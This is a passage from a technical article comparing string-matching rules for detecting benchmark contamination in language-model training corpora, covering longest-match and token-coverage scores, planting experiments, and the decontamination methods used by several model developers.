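| Length of item | Tokens needed at 0.08 (MBPP) | Tokens needed at 0.12 (GSM8K, smaller models) | Tokens needed at 0.20 (MATH, smallest model) |
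|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 100 tokens | 9 | 13 | 21 |
| 200 tokens | 17 | 25 | 41 |
| 400 tokens | 33 | 49 | 81 |

For 50-token items, the two lower thresholds therefore flag any match at all.

The GSM8K problem about 57 cars and 73 motorcycles scored 0.115 from a single match, "cars and 73 motorcycles". If that match has the minimum eight tokens, the whole problem has about 70. The problem counts as clean at 0.12, the best threshold for the two smaller Llama models, but is flagged at 0.10 and 0.11, the best thresholds for the two larger ones. The two larger models were also the ones that solved it, but the method partly produces this agreement because it favours thresholds that flag correctly answered items.

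A match this short has at least two possible explanations. The training text may have contained a reworded copy of the test question, with other words and numbers changed, so the leak would be larger than the match. Or it may have contained a different problem about cars and motorcycles. The model might still learn something from that problem, but that would be closer to ordinary practice than to having seen the test question.

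Item length also matters more when matches are short, because if most items' longest matches are eight to ten tokens, the score depends mainly on item length. For example, a 40-token problem with one eight-token stock phrase scores 0.20, while a 120-token problem with one such phrase scores 0.07. At a GSM8K threshold of 0.11, the longest-match rule flags only the shorter problem. If the longer problem contains three separate eight-token stock phrases, its token coverage is also 0.20, so a coverage rule with the same threshold flags both.

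Longer arithmetic problems probably tend to need more steps, so a ranking that puts short problems first may also put easy ones first, whether or not they leaked. The Pythia models showed no effect, but that doesn't rule this out, because they may have solved too few problems of any length. Singh and colleagues do not mention item length when they discuss the limits of their method. An easy test would be to rank the matched items by length alone, shortest first, and check whether the ConTAM curve looks the same.

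### Half the items flagged, and large estimated gains

Preferring the longest match can still mean flagging many items. Using the best score and threshold for each model, the researchers flagged, on average, more than half of the items in eight of the 13 benchmarks for the Llama 1 corpus. For the Pile, they flagged around half or more in four.

These shares may be too high. In simulations by Wei and colleagues, a threshold chosen by z-score usually flagged about twice as many items as were contaminated. It didn't always flag too many, though, and with heavily repeated MMLU items it flagged 4.7% in one condition and 32% in another. These errors may not occur with string matching, but flagging more than half of a benchmark is weak evidence that half of it leaked.

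The estimated gains were also large. For the 65-billion-parameter Llama model, the EPG was 25 points on Big Bench Hard, 18 on HumanEval and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. The Pythia gains ranged from about 2 to 8 points. A larger share of the Llama corpus matched the benchmarks, but the Llama models also gained more for each percentage point of items flagged.

Developers had usually reported much smaller effects, such as Llama 2's gain of 2.5 points on HellaSwag. Llama 2's developers used a different model and corpus, but their 40-token minimum for that benchmark would also exclude most of the matches that Singh and colleagues counted. Singh and colleagues conclude that developers underestimated contamination because the developers' rules produced too many false positives or false negatives.

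The 25 points on Big Bench Hard are a weak basis for that conclusion. An EPG of 25 means the model scored at least 25 points higher on the flagged items than on the clean ones. Big Bench Hard combines 23 tasks, from evaluating logical expressions to sorting words alphabetically. Items within a task often share wording, so a matching rule may flag most of one task and little of another. If the model is better at the tasks flagged most, the EPG will be high even without a leak. Calculating the gain within each task would show how much of the 25 points remains.

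### Longer minimum matches lost items that the models got right

Singh and colleagues tried minimum match lengths of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens. They found that the longer minimums left out items that raised the EPG on nearly every benchmark, and they count these items as false negatives.

The comparison's main example is PIQA with the 65-billion-parameter Llama model and the n-gram fraction. Raising the minimum match length from eight tokens to ten halved the share of items with any match, from 67.9% to 33.8%, so about a third of the benchmark had matches of eight or nine tokens but nothing longer. The EPG never exceeded about four points with the three longer minimums but rose higher with the eight-token minimum, so the model must have done better on the newly flagged items than on those still unflagged.

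PIQA is not an ideal example, because it is one of the two benchmarks where unrelated pieces of the answer may raise the score. Singh and colleagues found similar trends on most other benchmarks, which makes the general result more convincing. But eight was the shortest length they tried, so they haven't shown it is the best. A minimum of six or seven might find more items that the models got right, but also more stock phrases.

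The comparison didn't include rules based on characters, but the result suggests a weakness in them. Xu and colleagues search for strings of 50 characters, roughly ten English words. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a report on a search tool that also finds near matches, used ten tokens instead of 50 characters when it adapted their method. Because software splits some words into several tokens, 50 characters may correspond to somewhat more than ten tokens. Singh and colleagues began to lose items with an effect in this range, so a 50-character minimum probably misses some of them too. It would miss "cars and 73 motorcycles", which has 23 characters including spaces. Missing such short matches is a weakness only if they are really leaks.

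### Rare matches and skipped tokens

Requiring a match to occur more than once in the corpus also missed some items whose contamination affected scores, or made no difference. The researchers had expected frequent matches to be more useful to a model. The result may be because a minimum count tends to keep common phrases, such as "how much money does she have left", and drop distinctive phrases from leaked items, which may occur on only one page. The researchers tested minimum counts with the n-gram fraction, so the finding doesn't directly apply to the longest match.

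They argue that the developers of GPT-3 and PaLM probably defined contamination too strictly, and that this may explain why those developers saw little effect. The criticism fits PaLM's 70% threshold better than GPT-3's any-match rule, although GPT-3's rule still required at least eight matching words.

Skipping mismatched tokens made little difference. The researchers ranked each benchmark's items by coverage after extension, once with a skip budget of zero and once with a budget of five. The rank correlations between the two orders were between 0.978 and 0.997, where 1 means an identical order.

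A few items' scores can change a lot even when correlations are this high. One MATH item's score rose by 0.54, as one would expect for a lightly edited copy. The correlations also provide little evidence about the longest match. Skipping could help that measure more, because a single changed word can halve its score while barely lowering coverage.

### Larger models often gained more, but not always

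On about half the benchmarks, larger models gained more from the matches. Among the Llama models, this happened on GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval, MMLU and, less clearly, Big Bench Hard. On GSM8K and HumanEval, the larger models also seemed to benefit from weaker matches that looked like false positives for the smaller models.

The reverse happened on TriviaQA, HellaSwag, PIQA and COPA, where smaller Llama models gained more than larger ones. Singh and colleagues suggest that the larger models already did so well on these benchmarks that contamination could raise their scores only slightly. The Llama models did score highest on these four benchmarks.

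A controlled experiment supports the idea that model size can matter. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* compared models with one billion and eight billion parameters and found that adding complete translation test items to the training data inflated the larger model's scores 2.5 times as much. Because the researchers added the items themselves, the gain can't be due to easier test items, as an EPG might be.

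All seven models in the 2024 comparison had only been pre-trained, without the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compared contaminated and clean versions of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K and MBPP. The contaminated version's scores jumped when the test items appeared in its training data, then fell back to the clean version's level as training continued. Post-training could widen the gap again. A rule that shows no effect in a pre-trained model, as every rule did for Pythia on these two benchmarks, might therefore show one in an assistant built from that model.

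### What Singh and colleagues recommend

The researchers advise developers to run several contamination scores if possible, and to use the longest match if they run only one. They also recommend tuning the threshold for each benchmark and inspecting flagged items by hand where possible. Tuning requires no new search once developers have the contamination scores and the model's answers. This advice covers only string matching. The researchers also tried searching by embeddings in a small pilot, but it missed too many similar texts.

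The longest match is a reasonable default on the evidence of the 2024 comparison. Where it did worse than another rule, the gap was small. On HellaSwag it still found a clear effect in all seven models, and on Natural Questions it missed one effect that token coverage found. Token coverage, by contrast, missed every effect on GSM8K, MBPP and MATH. If those effects are partly due to item length, the longest match loses much of its advantage but is still no worse a choice than the other rules.

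Computing a second score takes little extra work, because the matches used for the longest-match score can also be used to calculate coverage after extension. When only one of the two scores flags an item, someone reading the matched documents can usually tell an edited copy from a collection of stock phrases.

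## Do other experiments support the longest-match rule?

Singh and colleagues had to infer from a model's answers which items had helped it. Researchers who plant benchmark items in a training corpus know which items leaked, and they can train another model without them for comparison. Several teams have done this, but none compared the longest match with token coverage, so their experiments neither confirm nor refute the 2024 result. Some of their findings are relevant to its assumptions, and a few support counting more than one match.

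### Planting test items in a small model's corpus

*Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* appeared in January 2024, ten months before Singh and colleagues' comparison. The researchers used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to train 124-million-parameter models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens of the Pile. They used three versions of this corpus. The first was unaltered, the second also contained the text of every test item, and the third contained each item's text with the test prompt and the correct answer. They trained three models on each version, with different random seeds, to see how much scores varied by chance.

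| Benchmark | Measure | Original corpus | Texts planted | Texts and answers planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | F1 (word overlap with the correct answer) | 9.07 | 9.78 | 11.45 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) | ROUGE-1 (word overlap with a reference summary) | 24.76 | 26.84 | 28.80 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative sentences) | Accuracy | 48.34% | 54.89% | 51.02% |
| MMLU | Accuracy | 22.87% | 23.03% | 23.13% |

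On SQuAD and CNN/Daily Mail, planting the answers raised scores by about two to three times as much as planting the texts alone. This matters for both matching rules, because neither gives extra weight to a match that contains the answer. Scores on MMLU, which has four options per question, and SST-2, which has two labels, were close to guessing, so these benchmarks show little. On MMLU, every version scored slightly below the 25% that guessing would give.

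The researchers repeated part of the experiment with a 774-million-parameter model trained on 19.8 billion tokens, including 60 planted copies of each item with its answer. ROUGE-1 rose from 27.47 to 28.43, and MMLU accuracy rose from 22.9% to 23.9%, still below chance.

### Deleting flagged documents

The researchers also tested overlap rules on the original corpus. They tried an any-match rule and Llama 2's token coverage, with several match lengths and thresholds. Each time, they deleted every document that contained a flagged sentence and retrained the model. The deletions removed between about 3% and more than 30% of the tokens.

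Scores did not change in a consistent way. In some cases the model did about as well after losing more than 30% of its training text. The researchers concluded that the rules often flag documents that are not contaminated.

This is plausible, but the experiment could hardly have shown the opposite. Planting the full text of every SQuAD item had raised F1 by only 0.7 points, so deleting partial copies was unlikely to lower it much. Deletion also removes ordinary text that the model learns English from, and that loss could hide or mimic the effect of removing leaked text.

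### Splitting the items when all of them had leaked

In another test, the researchers sorted the benchmark items with Llama 2's rule and compared scores between the subsets. They used higher thresholds than Llama 2's developers did. CNN/Daily Mail items counted as dirty at 85% token coverage and as clean below 75%, while the thresholds for SQuAD were 90% and 70%. The CNN/Daily Mail scores are overall ratings of summary quality between 0 and 1.

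| Subset | Items | Average coverage | Score, original model | Score, model with planted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail, clean | 704 | 73% | 0.574 | 0.650 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, not dirty | 9,203 | 80% | 0.590 | 0.695 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, dirty | 2,287 | 87% | 0.596 | 0.698 |
| SQuAD, clean | 571 | 67% | 9.09 | 9.92 |
| SQuAD, not dirty | 9,741 | 79% | 9.59 | 11.37 |
| SQuAD, dirty | 856 | 97% | 9.24 | 10.21 |

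Even the model that had seen every answer did not score clearly higher on the dirty items than on the rest. On SQuAD, scores were lower on the dirty items than on those that were not dirty. The researchers therefore warned against declaring a model unaffected because it scores similarly on clean and dirty items.

The warning is sound, but the test doesn't show that token coverage fails to find leaked items. The subsets have the same sizes and average coverage for both models. If the researchers had searched the corpus containing the planted items, every item would have had 100% coverage and counted as dirty, so they must have measured overlap with the original corpus. All the items had leaked to the planted model, including the "clean" ones, so no split based on the original corpus could have separated leaked items from unleaked ones.

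The original model's scores are more informative. It had no visible advantage on SQuAD items with 97% of their tokens in matches. This fits what GPT-3's developers found, which was that their corpus contained SQuAD's passages without the questions and answers. But a model with an F1 of 9 may be too weak to benefit from a partial leak. The researchers also didn't calculate a longest-match score, which might have ranked the same items in much the same order.

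### A nearly 500-fold difference between two rules that add up overlap

The study's document counts for CNN/Daily Mail show a gap like the one for SQuAD. At a threshold of 70%, Llama 2's rule with a minimum match of 14 tokens flagged 14.71% of training documents, while PaLM's rule with 8-grams flagged 0.03%.

The formulas alone can't explain the gap. Only 0.54% of documents shared even one 11-gram with the benchmark. Any document with an exact 14-token match also contains a matching 11-gram, so if both searches had counted the same units, Llama 2's rule could have flagged at most 0.54% of documents. The searches probably differed in some other way, so the figures provide little evidence about token coverage itself.

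### DataComp-LM found little difference, except on HellaSwag

*DataComp-LM* used a much stronger model, with seven billion parameters and 276 billion training tokens. The paper measured token coverage with matches of at least ten tokens and recalculated the model's scores on two subsets of each benchmark.

Leaving out items with more than 80% coverage hardly changed any score. Keeping only items with less than 20% coverage also made little difference on most benchmarks, including MMLU, but HellaSwag was a notable exception. The developers thought that the 20% threshold might produce many false positives and that the 80% threshold might miss some contaminated items.

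The developers also tested HellaSwag and MMLU by removing text and retraining. They looked for pages that contained a question and at least one of its answer options, then deleted the matching question and option strings. For MMLU, they searched only for the last sentence of each question so that they would miss fewer copies because of formatting differences. The rule flagged 0.007% of the corpus for MMLU, and the developers still found many false positives when they inspected the results.

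| Benchmark | Score before removal | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.8 | 52.7 |
| HellaSwag | 77.9 | 78.4 |

Both scores rose slightly after the copies were deleted, probably by chance, so copies of whole questions with an option had not noticeably inflated them. On HellaSwag, this is a reason to doubt that a high EPG measures contamination. The model scored lower on the clean subset, as all seven models did in the 2024 comparison, but deleting the copies did not lower its score, so the flagged items may just have been easier.

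There is another explanation, however. Singh and colleagues suspected that a model assigns a higher probability to HellaSwag's correct endings when scattered pieces of those endings appear in its training data. The removal rule would have left most such pieces in the corpus, because it required the question and an option on the same page. The developers would have had to delete these shorter pieces as well to distinguish the two explanations.

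### More copies help, and more training makes models forget

Later experiments chose at random which items to plant in the training data, which avoids the problem that flagged items may be easier. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) combined questions from seven benchmarks, including HellaSwag, PIQA and MMLU. They held out 10,000 questions and inserted other groups 4, 12, 36 or 144 times, each question with its correct answer. Every group had the same mixture of benchmarks, so a higher score on a planted group was very likely due to planting.

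A model with 1.6 billion parameters was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that an influential study found efficient. It correctly answered 52% of the held-out questions, 68% of the questions planted four times, 82% of those planted 12 times and 95% of those planted 144 times.

In the 2024 comparison, requiring a match to occur several times in the corpus did not help. But the planting experiment shows that repetition matters a lot when the repeated text is the item itself.

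Repetition does not always raise scores, though. In the GPT-2 experiment, scores on SQuAD, SST-2 and MMLU rose with the first few copies but began to fall at around ten. With 20 copies, some were lower than without any planted items.

The effect also fades as a model trains on other text. Bordt and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters on different amounts of text. Twelve planted copies raised accuracy by 18 points at about 40 tokens per parameter, but they found no clear effect at 300. They also inserted four copies of each item into the training data of OLMo-7B, an open model. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 points across four benchmarks, but 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

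*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) used the same benchmark questions in a training run that combined many experiments. It again found that more copies had a larger effect and that the model could forget them. Even an exact copy in the corpus may therefore leave the final score unchanged, in which case a rule that finds the copy would gain no EPG.

### Two teams used the longest match without testing it

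Bordt and colleagues used the longest-match score to measure how much their questions already overlapped with the training corpus. Most of the 44,000 questions had little overlap, but some from BoolQ, MMLU and ARC-Easy had a lot.

One ARC-Easy question describes how people in colonial America kept ice from melting and asks which material would best insulate an icehouse today. The corpus contained the whole question with four options, including the correct one, "foam blocks". As with BoolQ's copied passages, the longest-match score and token coverage would both be high, even though the passage did not mark which option was correct.

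*Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* used the longest match to clean its translation benchmarks before deliberately adding contamination. It removed the items in which one match covered more than 70% of the source sentence or of its translation, which were about 10% of the total. That threshold is far above the 8% to 12% that typically worked best in the 2024 comparison, even though Muhammed Yusuf Kocyigit worked on both studies.

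Neither team checked whether the longest match predicted inflated scores better than token coverage did. Their choice of the longest match shows that researchers find it convenient, but it isn't independent evidence that the method is accurate.

### Evidence for counting separate pieces

One result in the translation study bears directly on adding up matches. The researchers planted some items in the training data as complete pairs, with the source sentence and its translation together in the test's format. They planted other pairs as two separate texts, far apart. For a third group, they planted only the translation.

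Complete pairs inflated scores the most, followed by separated pairs and then translations alone. The extra inflation from separated pairs was larger in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter model.

Suppose an item has 80 tokens, 40 in the source sentence and 40 in the translation, and the minimum match is eight tokens. The scores would be as follows.

| What the corpus contains | Longest match | Token coverage | N-gram fraction | Observed inflation |
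|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Smallest |
| Both sentences, far apart | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 | Intermediate |
| Both sentences together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Largest |

The longest match gives the first two cases the same score, although the separated source sentence made a difference. Token coverage gives the last two the same score, although the complete pair had a larger effect. Only the n-gram fraction ranks all three cases in the order of their observed effects.

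The experiment didn't test the rules, so its result is only a hint. The pieces were whole sentences, much longer than the stock phrases that Singh and colleagues wanted to ignore, and the complete pairs also had the advantage of being in the test's format. But the result contradicts the idea that only one match can matter.

*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) supports the same conclusion. The researchers planted ten near copies of a text in a model's training data, with a few tokens replaced in each, and tested how well they could tell from the model's behaviour that it had trained on the text. Replacing four tokens in each copy lowered their score only from 0.90 to 0.87, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers concluded that overlapping fragments from several slightly different copies all contribute to what a model memorises.

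Small edits can therefore lower the longest-match score much more than they lower memorisation. Changing four evenly spaced tokens in an 80-token item leaves no run longer than about 16 tokens, so without a skip budget the longest-match score falls to about 0.20, while token coverage stays at 0.95. However, the experiment measured memorisation, not benchmark scores, and its fragments came from versions of one text, so it doesn't show that a model gains anything from eight-token phrases on unrelated pages.

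### An experiment that would decide between the rules

A direct test would plant pieces of benchmark items so that the two scores disagree, then measure which pieces raise accuracy. For items of 80 tokens and a minimum match of eight, a researcher could randomly divide the items into these groups:

| What the researcher plants | Token coverage | Longest match |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| One run of 8 tokens | 0.10 | 0.10 |
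| Five separate runs of 8 tokens in five unrelated documents | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| The same kind of runs in one document, with other wording between them | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| One run of 40 tokens | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The whole item | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If five scattered runs raised accuracy no more than one run did, it would be correct to count only the longest match. If they raised accuracy as much as one run of 40 tokens, token coverage would be the better measure. If they raised accuracy only when all five came from the same document, a rule that adds up matches within each document would be better than either.

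The group with one short run would also test whether such a short match can raise scores by itself. Singh and colleagues' best thresholds often flagged items with only eight or ten matching tokens. If planting a run of that length had no effect, the gains they measured at those thresholds probably arose because the flagged items were easier or because more text had leaked around the matches.

The planted pieces would have to contain the answer equally often in every group that received partial text. Otherwise the researcher might mistake the effect of including the answer for the effect of a longer match. The experiment should also include benchmarks where the model writes its answer and benchmarks where the researcher compares the probabilities of whole answers, since scattered pieces may help only with the second kind.

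The corpus can already contain matches. Random assignment would spread them evenly across the groups, so the experiment would still measure the effect of the added text. Near-duplicate items are a bigger problem, because adding one to the corpus could help the model answer another in the control group. Bordt and colleagues found two PIQA items that ask how to close a cabinet, with the solutions "push the door shut" and "shut the door". They removed thousands of questions to avoid such pairs.

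The experiment would need many items. For a model with 774 million parameters, they found that four complete copies raised accuracy by 15 points. If accuracy is around 50%, detecting a difference of that size between two groups with 80% probability takes about 175 items per group. If partial copies had a fifth of the effect, it would take about 4,400 per group. Six groups would then need 26,400 items, fewer than the 44,000 questions they assembled. The researcher should also spread the copies throughout training, because models forget text that appears only early on.

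A second model trained without the planted text would show what the contaminated model would have scored on each item without the leak. The two models could share the first part of their training, which is how the translation researchers reduced their total training compute by 54%.

Testing what the model can recite would be easier than measuring accuracy, but less reliable. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) gave seven models the opening 80% of each problem from the 2026 AIME, which was held after all seven were released. In 6.2% of cases, a model still completed the problem exactly. A short ending such as "Find m+n" is easy to guess, so an exact completion doesn't prove that a model had seen the problem.

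Planting would show which kinds of overlap inflate scores, but not how often each kind occurs in real corpora. To find out, the researcher could take an ordinary corpus, delete the passages that overlap with items flagged only by token coverage, and retrain the model. If accuracy fell more on those items than on similar unflagged items, the longest-match rule would be missing real contamination.

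## What do developers use now, and what does exact matching miss?

When Meta's developers checked Llama 3 for contamination, they followed Singh and colleagues' advice to tune a threshold for each benchmark, but they measured token coverage instead of the longest match. They scored each item by the share of its tokens that lay in an 8-gram found at least once in the training corpus. They explained that Singh and colleagues had found 8-gram overlap accurate for many datasets. Meta published its report in July 2024, four months before the preprint of the comparison, so the developers may have relied on results from before those that favoured the longest match.

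### What token coverage found for Llama 3

The developers searched for text from 21 benchmarks and published estimates for 15, including AGIEval, a collection of questions from exams written for people.

| Benchmark | Share flagged | EPG, 8 billion parameters | EPG, 70 billion | EPG, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 99% | 2.4 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| AGIEval | 98% | 8.5 | 19.9 | 16.3 |
| BoolQ | 96% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
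| Big Bench Hard | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| WorldSense | 73% | −3.1 | −0.4 | 3.9 |
| SIQA | 63% | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| MATH | 1% | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| SQuAD | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A high flag rate is a poor guide to how much contamination raises scores. The rule flagged about half the items in both PIQA and Natural Questions, but the estimated gain was around eight points on PIQA and one point on Natural Questions.

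The largest gains come from very small clean subsets. The 405-billion-parameter model scored 85.9% on Big Bench Hard, so an EPG of 41 points means it scored about 45% on the clean items. Those items make up only 5% of the benchmark, about the size of one of its 23 tasks, so the 41 points may mostly measure how hard one or two tasks are.

The figures for SQuAD and MATH are misleading in the other direction. The table gives the share of items flagged at the threshold with the largest gain, and that share means little when no threshold shows a gain. The developers note that low thresholds flagged many items in both benchmarks without showing any gain, so SQuAD's 0% does not mean that its text was missing from the corpus.

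The developers gave no estimate for DROP, HumanEval, MBPP, MMLU, MMLU-Pro or RACE, a reading-comprehension benchmark. For HumanEval, MBPP, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, they said that 8-gram overlap remained too high even with stricter thresholds and suggested that these benchmarks might need another method.

The longest match would have been an obvious second score. In the 2024 comparison, it found effects that token coverage after extension missed on five benchmarks: HumanEval, MBPP, MMLU, GSM8K and MATH. Llama 3's token coverage gave no estimate for the first three and almost no gain for the other two. A second score would have been most informative on these five, though none of this shows that the longest match would have found contamination in Llama 3.

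### Adding up matches within one document

*Olmo 3* describes a tool called decon, which the Allen Institute for AI built to remove benchmark text from training data. The developers of *K2-Horizon* adapted it for their own corpus. The tool adds up matches, but only those that lie close together in one training document. It works as follows:

1. The program divides each benchmark item into a question, an answer and, if there is one, a passage. It builds an index that shows which items contain each n-gram. The default n-gram has five tokens, but K2-Horizon's developers used eight for questions so that a match would need a longer overlap.
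2. It samples n-grams from a training document and looks them up in the index. Most lookups find nothing.
3. When it finds a match, it moves left and right through the document and records which other n-grams from the same item occur there. It stops following an item after 11 misses, so a small edit doesn't end the search.
4. It calculates how much of the question it has found, giving rare n-grams more weight.
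5. If the item has an answer or a passage, it looks for them near the question and combines the results into one score.
6. It lowers the scores of short items, except for perfect matches.
7. It marks the document as contaminated if the score reaches a cut-off. K2-Horizon's developers set this at 0.85 and deleted the whole document.

The question's score in step 4 is

O = total weight of the question's n-grams found in the document / total weight of all the question's n-grams,

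where each distinct n-gram counts once. If all the weights were equal, this would be the n-gram fraction for a single stretch of text. The tool instead uses inverse document frequency, a standard weight in search engines that is lower for a string found in many texts.

For example, suppose a question has ten different n-grams. Six are stock wording with a weight of 1 each, and four are distinctive with a weight of 4 each, so the total weight is 22. A document with only the stock wording would have an n-gram fraction of 0.60 but a weighted score of 6/22, or 0.27. A document with only the distinctive n-grams would have an n-gram fraction of 0.40 but a weighted score of 16/22, or 0.73.

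The tool also handles copied passages, which distort both token coverage and the longest match. Its search starts from the question. When an item has a question, an answer and a passage, they normally contribute 70%, 20% and 10% of the score. A web page with a BoolQ passage but not its question would therefore not count as contamination. If a question has fewer than 20 distinct n-grams, the tool reduces the question's weight by up to half and gives more weight to the other parts.

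The documentation is inconsistent about short questions. According to its text, short texts are less informative and so require stronger matches. But its formula makes long texts harder to flag, because it leaves the scores of texts of up to 20 tokens unchanged and cuts the scores of texts of 50 tokens or more by a fifth. The relevant setting is called "perfect match decay", so the developers probably meant that a short text needs a perfect match and that the required score falls as the text gets longer.

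### A tolerant search with a strict cut-off

This method doesn't add up fragments from unrelated documents, which Singh and colleagues objected to. In the version of Anna's problem that never leaked, each stock phrase came from a different page. The longest, "went to the store to buy a dozen eggs", contains five of the question's 39 5-grams, counting words instead of tokens. If every 5-gram had equal weight, no page would score above 0.13.

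It works less well on the edited reprint, where Anna became Maria and jam became honey. The unchanged pieces contain 26 of the question's 39 5-grams, so the question would score at most 0.67. The reprint also included the answer, which counts for 25% of the total when an item has no passage, and this would raise the total to 0.75. With 8-grams, as in K2-Horizon, the total would be 0.60. Both totals are below 0.85, so the page would stay in the corpus.

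A single edit can save a copy from deletion. Changing one token in the middle of a question stops eight 8-grams from matching. If all n-grams have equal weight and the answer matches, the copy's score falls below 0.85 unless the question has at least 47 tokens. If the benchmark item has no answer to match, that minimum rises to 61 tokens.

The search tolerates interruptions, but the cut-off limits removal mostly to near-exact copies. The results in *K2-Horizon* fit this, since about 172,000 of the 197,149 matches its developers removed scored 0.95 or higher. These counts don't show how many edited copies scored below 0.85. Since the developers deleted only a tiny fraction of their documents, they could probably have used a lower cut-off without removing too much data.

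The number of matches per document is a clue to where the copies came from. For Big Bench Hard's causal judgement task, the developers found 565 matches in 32 documents, about 18 per document, which suggests that some documents reproduced large parts of the test. For Codeforces programming problems, they found 3,826 matches in 3,730 documents, so most of those documents contained just one problem.

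The developers searched the corpus for text from 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results. Text from the other 190 may still be there, except where it appeared in the same document as a match for one of the 18. Anyone who later tests the models on another benchmark would have to search for contamination again.

The tool could help with that too, although its developers designed it to clean training data. Each match links one document to one benchmark item, so a researcher could score each item by its highest-scoring match and flag the items above a threshold. A ConTAM plot could then show whether this score separates inflated items better than the longest match does. The threshold would need tuning for this purpose, because a high one would leave edited copies in the clean subset.

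### One shared string is still enough for some developers

Some developers still use any-match rules. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 13,565 command-line tasks that another model had written. They flagged a task if any 13 consecutive tokens in its description also occurred in Terminal-Bench 2.0 or TB Lite, two benchmarks of command-line work.

They found no overlap in their own data. Among six other training sets they checked, only TerminalTraj had any, with 0.2% of its tasks matching TB Lite and 0.5% matching Terminal-Bench. TerminalTraj has about 5,500 tasks, so 0.5% is roughly 27. These percentages are shares of the training tasks, so they don't show how much of either benchmark leaked. The 27 tasks could all match one Terminal-Bench task or each match a different one.

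The zero result for their own data rules out long verbatim copies of the task descriptions, but a synthetic task can describe the same work in different words. The check compared only the descriptions, not the files or the tests used to judge whether a solution is correct. The researchers mainly evaluated their models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a modified version they didn't check separately.

Data-cleaning software from the chip company NVIDIA uses a similar rule by default. NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination* lists default maximums of 13 for n-gram size and ten for the number of matches. An older guide, NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination/Deduplication*, says the program cuts matching n-grams out of documents unless they occur in the corpus more often than the user allows. GPT-3's developers cleaned their corpus in much the same way in 2020. The default settings don't show which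 rule NVIDIA used for its own models.

Microsoft's developers combined two kinds of rule. As *Phi-4 Technical Report* explains, they classed a training text as contaminated if it shared one 13-gram with a benchmark item, apart from the common phrases they tried to exempt. They also classed it as contaminated if the following ratio exceeded a limit:

number of shared 7-grams / number of 7-grams in the training text or the benchmark item, whichever is smaller.

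The denominator matters when the two texts differ in length. If a training text has twenty 7-grams and all of them occur in an item with 100, the ratio is 1, while an n-gram fraction calculated from the item would be 0.20. This rule can therefore catch a short excerpt that the other rules in this family would miss.

### A rule close to the longest match

*Hubble* (2025) uses a procedure closer to a longest-match rule. The researchers planted chosen texts in training data to study what models memorise, so they needed to know exactly how many copies of each the corpus contained. For texts of 11 to 40 tokens, they looked for complete copies. For a longer text of n tokens, they looked for strings of n/2 tokens, starting a new one every n/4 tokens, and removed training documents that matched.

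For an 80-token text, this means searching for tokens 1 to 40, 21 to 60 and 41 to 80. The search finds a 40-token match only if it begins at token 1, 21 or 41. A match from token 10 to 55 covers 46 tokens, or 58% of the text, but the search would miss it because it contains none of the three strings. Any match covering about three quarters of the text or more will contain at least one of them. The rule therefore acts like a longest-match score with a threshold between 0.5 and 0.75, depending on where the match lies.

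The researchers treated test sets differently because test items are usually very short, and removing every document that matched one could have discarded too much text. Instead, they kept the documents and dropped any test item that appeared word for word in the corpus. They also inspected matched documents by hand.

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a rule that adds up matches. The developers of this cybersecurity model searched their post-training data with a sliding window of eight tokens and flagged an item if more than half of its tokens matched one retrieved piece of text. Counting matches from only one piece of text keeps stock phrases in unrelated documents from adding up, and the threshold of one half is low enough to catch the reprint of Anna's problem. Meta's developers checked Llama 3's post-training data less thoroughly, looking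 only for exact matches with the benchmark prompts.

These are the main differences between the published rules:

| Source | String length | Adds up matches? | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 tokens | Yes, across the corpus | Tuned for each benchmark |
| *Phi-4 Technical Report* | 13-grams and 7-grams | Only the 7-grams | One 13-gram, or a set share of 7-grams |
| Xu and colleagues | 50 characters | Yes, across the corpus | 80% of strings |
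| *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* | 8 tokens | Yes, within one piece of text | More than 50% of tokens |
| *Hubble*, long texts | Half the text | No | One match |
| *Olmo 3* | 5 tokens by default | Yes, within one document | A set score |
| *K2-Horizon* | 8 tokens | Yes, within one document | 0.85 |
| NVIDIA, default settings | Up to 13-grams | No | One match, unless it is common |
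| Ivison and colleagues | 13 tokens | No | One match |

None of these rules uses the longest-match score that Singh and colleagues recommended. Developers use most of them to clean training data, where a false positive removes only one document, so they had less reason to worry about stock phrases. The table covers only developers who publish their rules in some detail.

### How one inserted word affects each score

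All the rules in the table require exact string matches, so an inserted or changed word splits a copy into shorter matches. Token coverage adds up these matches, while the longest-match score counts only the longest.

Suppose a web page copies a 40-token item but inserts extra words, spaced as evenly as possible. The scores below use n = 8.

| Inserted words | Lengths of the matching pieces | Token coverage | N-gram fraction | Longest match | Shares a 13-gram? |
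|---|---|---|---|---|---|
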